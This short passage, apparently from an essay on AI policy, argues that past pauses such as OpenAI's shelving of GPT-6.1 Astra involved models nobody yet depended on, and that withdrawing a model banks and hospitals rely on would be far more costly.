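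The pauses, like OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, also involved models that the public didn't yet depend on. A developer loses money and time by delaying such a model. Withdrawing one that thousands of banks and hospitals already rely on would also harm their customers and patients, and no AI company had to attempt that in 2026.
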